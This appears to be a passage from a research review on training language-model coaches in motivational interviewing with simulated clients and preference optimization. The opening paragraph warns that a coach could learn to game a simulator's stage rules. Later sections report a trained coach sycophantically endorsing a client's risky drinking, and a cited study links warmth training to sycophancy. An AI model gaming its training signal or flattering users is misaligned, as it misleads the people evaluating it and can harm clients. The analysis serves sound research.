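A coach may also learn a simulator's rules. Yang and colleagues gave CAMI a step that infers which stage the simulated client has reached, and it was right 93.3% of the time with GPT-4o and 88.6% with Llama 3.1 70B. Judging readiness is a legitimate part of MI, but these results show that a coach can easily infer a simulator's stages from the conversation. Training could teach it to exploit them, for instance by naming possible motivations until the client moved on. Testing the trained coach with a simulator that uses different rules would reveal some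 of this exploitation, although the two simulators could share a weakness.

ResistClient's labels also describe only whether the client cooperates in the session, and don't separate change talk from sustain talk. This limits its use for health coaching, where a client can be ambivalent about smoking and still get on well with the coach. *Beyond Compliance* acknowledges that clients from other cultures may resist differently, and people discussing cigarettes or exercise instead of depression or family conflict probably do too. Researchers could repeat the training with health-coaching transcripts, but they would need counsellors to define new triggers.

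### Checking simulated clients against people

Researchers could validate simulated clients directly by applying the ABAB design to people who are ambivalent about their own smoking, drinking or inactivity. They would build simulated clients from some of the participants and test them against the rest. When the coach starts prescribing, the simulated clients' resistance should increase about as much as the people's does. The simulated clients should also vary as much from one another as the people do, and rank several coaches in the same order. Matching the overall cooperation rate would not be enough, because a client that resists at random can match it.

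No published study appears to have done this for MI. Zhou and colleagues' human customers were playing assigned roles, and so were the human clients in *Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (2026). There, the simulated clients disclosed their problems sooner and in a more structured way than the human role-players, who took longer to clarify theirs. Trainees relied more on reflecting facts with the simulated clients and did more to guide the conversation with people.

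Zhu and colleagues used transcripts of real smokers, but those smokers had talked only to MIBot, a coach that rarely prescribes. The transcripts can show how paid volunteers respond to that kind of coach, but they contain almost no examples of how the same people would react to a prescriptive one.

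## Penalising confrontation in training, and what it costs

A coach can also learn from existing records of client resistance, without a simulated client. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) trained three small language models this way to stop arguing with clients and lecturing them. All three then did less to keep the conversation on the change the client had come to discuss, and only two became measurably better at respecting the client's position.

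### Confrontation and capitulation

When a client voices sustain talk, a coach using MI should roll with resistance, which means accepting what the client says without arguing, while leaving the subject of change open. A coach can fail by confronting the client, for instance by arguing, warning or telling them what to do. It can also fail by capitulating, which means agreeing that no change is needed or moving to a more comfortable subject. MITI has behaviour counts for persuading and confronting but none for capitulating.

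Chen and colleagues score each reply from 0 to 3 on two scales:

- **Goal persistence** is how well the reply keeps the possible change in view. Dropping the subject, or endorsing the client's case against changing, gets a 0. Drifting gets a 1, keeping the subject alive gets a 2, and a 3 also requires a concrete opening to explore it.
- **Relational attunement** is how well the reply meets the client's position and respects their freedom to choose. Arguing, warning and unrequested advice get a 0, and generic sympathy gets a 1. An accurate reflection gets a 2. A 3 requires the coach to reflect the feeling underneath or say openly that the choice is the client's.

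A score of 2 or more counts as high, which gives four outcomes.

| | Low attunement | High attunement |
|---|---|---|
| High persistence | Confrontation | Rolling with resistance |
| Low persistence | Collapse | Capitulation |

"Confrontation" is broader here than in MITI. It includes unrequested advice, which MITI counts as persuading, so it covers much of what counts as prescribing. It also includes replies that stay on topic but offer the client only generic sympathy.

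### Recorded sustain talk

The client remarks come from AnnoMI. Wu, Balloccu and colleagues found 346 videos demonstrating good or bad MI, obtained permission to use 119, and paid for professional transcripts (*ANNO-MI*). About a fifth of the 133 conversations concern alcohol and a sixth concern smoking.

*Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023) reports that therapists in the videos demonstrating good practice most often answered sustain talk with a reflection (37% of the time), while those in the videos demonstrating poor practice mostly answered it with advice or information (54%). Advice and information also rose from about 30% to about 60% of therapists' remarks during the middle of the poor sessions. This increase is drift in human coaches, although they were acting out bad practice on purpose.

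Chen and colleagues chose 452 points at which a client had just voiced sustain talk. At each point, they gave a model up to 12 preceding turns and asked it for the coach's next reply. They trained on 298 of these points and tested on 142, with no topic appearing in both groups. Some points may be mislabelled, because a single expert labelled 126 of the 133 conversations and experts agree only moderately when labelling client talk.

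Before any training, the models had a short prompt that gave the topic and the client's goal but didn't mention MI.

| Model | Rolled with resistance | Confronted | Capitulated | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 24% | 7% | 14% |

These figures support the claim that language-model coaches prescribe by default, at least for small models with little guidance and a reluctant client. They come from a setting that adds randomness to the model's choice of words, which brings out more failures. When Qwen3 always chose its most likely next word, 85% of its replies to the test clients rolled with resistance.

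Chen and colleagues think capitulation is rare because developers train models to be helpful and assertive. The same training may make models compliant as clients and pushy as coaches, since moving towards behaviour change appears helpful in both roles.

### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to first building a reward model from people's preferences and then running reinforcement learning against it. DPO needs only a conversation, a preferred reply *w* and a rejected reply *l*. The loss for one such pair, which training tries to reduce, is

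loss = −log σ( β × [ log(P(*w*) / P₀(*w*)) − log(P(*l*) / P₀(*l*)) ] )

P is the probability the model being trained assigns to a reply, P₀ is the probability the original model assigned to it, and σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original.

Chen and colleagues mostly used a β of 0.5. At the start of training, P equals P₀, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.41. Leaving the preferred reply's probability unchanged and cutting the rejected one's to a quarter gives the same loss, because log 4 is also 1.39.

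A model can lower its training loss just by making rejected replies less likely. If it would never have given those replies, its behaviour doesn't change. Chen and colleagues ran into this when all the rejected replies came from a model scripted to be a bad counsellor. The coach learned to rank about 80% of the preference pairs correctly but kept replying as before. Its replies changed only after they added failed replies that the coach had produced itself.

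When a model does learn to avoid a rejected reply, it may also lose what that reply did well. In one training pair, the rejected reply blames a client's drinking for all their other problems, tells them to set a quit date within a week or two and recommends an inpatient programme. The preferred reply accepts that it is hard to know where to begin and asks what feels most important, but doesn't mention drinking. Both replies scored 3 for persistence, so the pair doesn't reward keeping the conversation on the client's drinking.

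### What the training changed

Chen and colleagues built sets of training pairs that shared a pool of preferred replies. The sets differed in whether the rejected replies confronted the client or capitulated. For each test point, a judge model compared the trained coach's reply with the untrained model's. It picked which reply better maintained the session's goal and, separately, which better respected the client's autonomy. In the table, 0.5 means no difference from the untrained model, with ties counting as half a win.

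| Model and method | Persistence (95% interval) | Attunement (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, confrontation penalised | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |
| Qwen2.5, confrontation penalised | 0.39 (0.34–0.43) | 0.51 (0.46–0.56) |
| Llama 3.1, confrontation penalised | 0.38 (0.33–0.42) | 0.55 (0.51–0.60) |
| Qwen3, capitulation penalised | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) | 0.53 (0.45–0.61) |
| Qwen3, both penalised equally | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
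| Qwen3, trained to imitate good replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| Qwen3, extra instruction and no training | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |

Penalising confrontation lowered persistence on all three models, in all nine training runs. Attunement rose on Qwen3 and Llama but not on Qwen2.5, which had confronted clients most. Letting Qwen3 move further from its original behaviour, with a β of 0.05, made the trade-off steeper, with persistence at 0.26 and attunement at 0.73.

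One test client said he doesn't drink beers in quick succession and has only five or six over an evening. The untrained Qwen3 answered that this could still be binge drinking and asked how he felt about that. After training, it told him he had made a good point and that how he drank mattered more than the total. The coach had stopped challenging him, but it now agreed with a claim that could harm him. A coach rolling with resistance might have said, "You pace yourself. What made you want to talk about your drinking?"

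Penalising capitulation had no significant effect on Qwen3, which had seldom capitulated before training. The result is less informative for the other two models, which capitulated so rarely that Chen and colleagues could build only 20 training pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama. Llama's persistence even fell slightly.

The extra instruction was one sentence that told Qwen3 to reflect the client's position and honour their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. It raised attunement far more than training did, with no significant loss of persistence (p = 0.20). Chen and colleagues conclude that preference optimization causes the loss of persistence and that attunement itself needn't reduce it. But they tried the instruction once, on one model, and the interval for persistence includes the 0.40 that training produced. The instruction also covered both attunement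 and persistence, whereas the penalty targeted only one failure.

The imitation result also complicates their explanation. Training Qwen3 to copy good replies, without showing it any bad ones, lowered persistence at least as much as penalising confrontation did. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, found a similar side effect of imitation. They trained five models on warmer versions of ordinary chatbot replies, and error rates rose by about 7 percentage points on factual and medical questions, and by 11 points when the user had stated a wrong belief. Asking for warmth in the prompt had a weaker and less consistent effect. Training towards one conversational quality can therefore weaken another, with or without DPO.

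### How much persistence was lost

On the 0-to-3 scales, Qwen3 averaged 2.92 for persistence both before and after training against confrontation, and the share of its replies that rolled with resistance stayed at about 85%. So although the trained coach's win rate of 0.40 means its reply was more often judged the weaker in side-by-side comparisons, most of its replies still worked toward the change. The scale may be too lenient, however, because the reply that agreed with the beer drinker scored 2, while the judge's instructions assign a 0 for endorsing a client's case against changing.

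The side-by-side comparison may have the opposite fault of giving credit for pushing, because its prompt asked only which reply better kept the goal alive. When scoring single replies, the judge had to quote the words that kept the change alive and was told that persistence is different from pushiness. After training, 22% of Qwen3's replies contained phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered", down from 31%, so some of the lost persistence may be the prescribing that the training was supposed to remove. More persistence also isn't always better, since therapists in AnnoMI's poor sessions scored higher for it than those in the good ones (1.95 against 1.66).

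Human coders had trouble with the same distinction. Three people from the researchers' wider circle, each with two years of counselling training, each scored 96 replies. Their average agreement (weighted kappa) was only 0.13 on persistence and 0.42 on attunement. One coder, who gave pushy replies high marks for persistence, caused most of the disagreement on that scale; agreement between the other two was 0.65. The coders also compared 50 pairs of replies. Excluding ties, their majority choice matched the judge's 76% of the time on persistence and 71% on attunement. These comparisons give some support to the direction of the results but little to their exact size.

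Each test also ends after a single reply, so it would miss a coach who concedes a point to the beer drinker and returns to his drinking two turns later, which could be good MI. The models are small too, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at separating respect from agreement.

It is also unclear how much a less persistent coach would harm clients. *Development and differentiability of three brief interventions for risky alcohol use* describes a trial by Morgenstern and colleagues in which outcomes were similar for participants who received four sessions of MI, a version of MI without direction, or no treatment. Since full MI did no better than no treatment, the trial can't show what direction contributes.

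### A counterweight in the reward

If a reward only penalises prescribing, a reply that agrees with the beer drinker scores as well as one that rolls with resistance, because neither prescribes. The reward also needs to take points away when the coach gives up on the change. The invented scores below show how the choice of reward affects the ratings of four possible replies to him.

| Reply | Persistence | Attunement | Attunement alone | Sum | Lower of the two |
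|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's binge drinking. You need to cut down." | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| "I hear you. But what is it doing to your health?" | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| "Good point. It's how you drink that counts." | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| "You pace yourself, and you still came to talk about drinking." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Rewarding attunement alone can't separate the last two replies. Adding the attunement and persistence scores rules out agreement but lets high persistence make up for poor listening, so the second reply ties with the fourth. The fourth reply comes out clearly ahead only when the reward is the lower of the two scores.

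Chen and colleagues conclude that training needs a signal against both confrontation and capitulation, but penalising both equally still made Qwen3 less persistent, while making it modestly more attuned. Examples of blatant capitulation probably do little to offset the loss of persistence because the model rarely capitulates that openly. Scoring persistence in every reply would also catch milder concessions, provided the judge detected them. Long and colleagues used a somewhat similar reward, which included a score for cultivating change talk.

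Scoring a second goal to balance the first has helped in a related task. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer therapy questions and had a language model, playing 50 different patients, compare the answers. A model trained with DPO for empathy alone won 93.6% of its comparisons on empathy but 47.8% on safety. When safety was added to the training objective, the model won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. The safety advantage over the untrained model shrank and lost statistical significance once the researchers added three or four more goals, so a balancing goal may need to be one of only a few that the reward measures. Clinicians who checked a later version agreed poorly about which answers were safer (kappa 0.18).

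In training with a simulated client, the counterweight to the confrontation penalty should depend on what the coach says, because a compliant client talks about change unprompted. This change talk would hide the coach's failure to raise the subject, just as it hides prescribing. Even MITI's score for cultivating change talk may be unreliable, since compliant clients inflated it for Zhu and colleagues' confrontational coach.

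If the reward meant to offset the penalty on confrontation were too strong, it would bring the pressure back. Chen and colleagues regard persistence as legitimate in MI because the client chose the goal. But a client can also think it over and decide against changing, and rewarding the coach for every mention of the change would train it to keep raising the subject.
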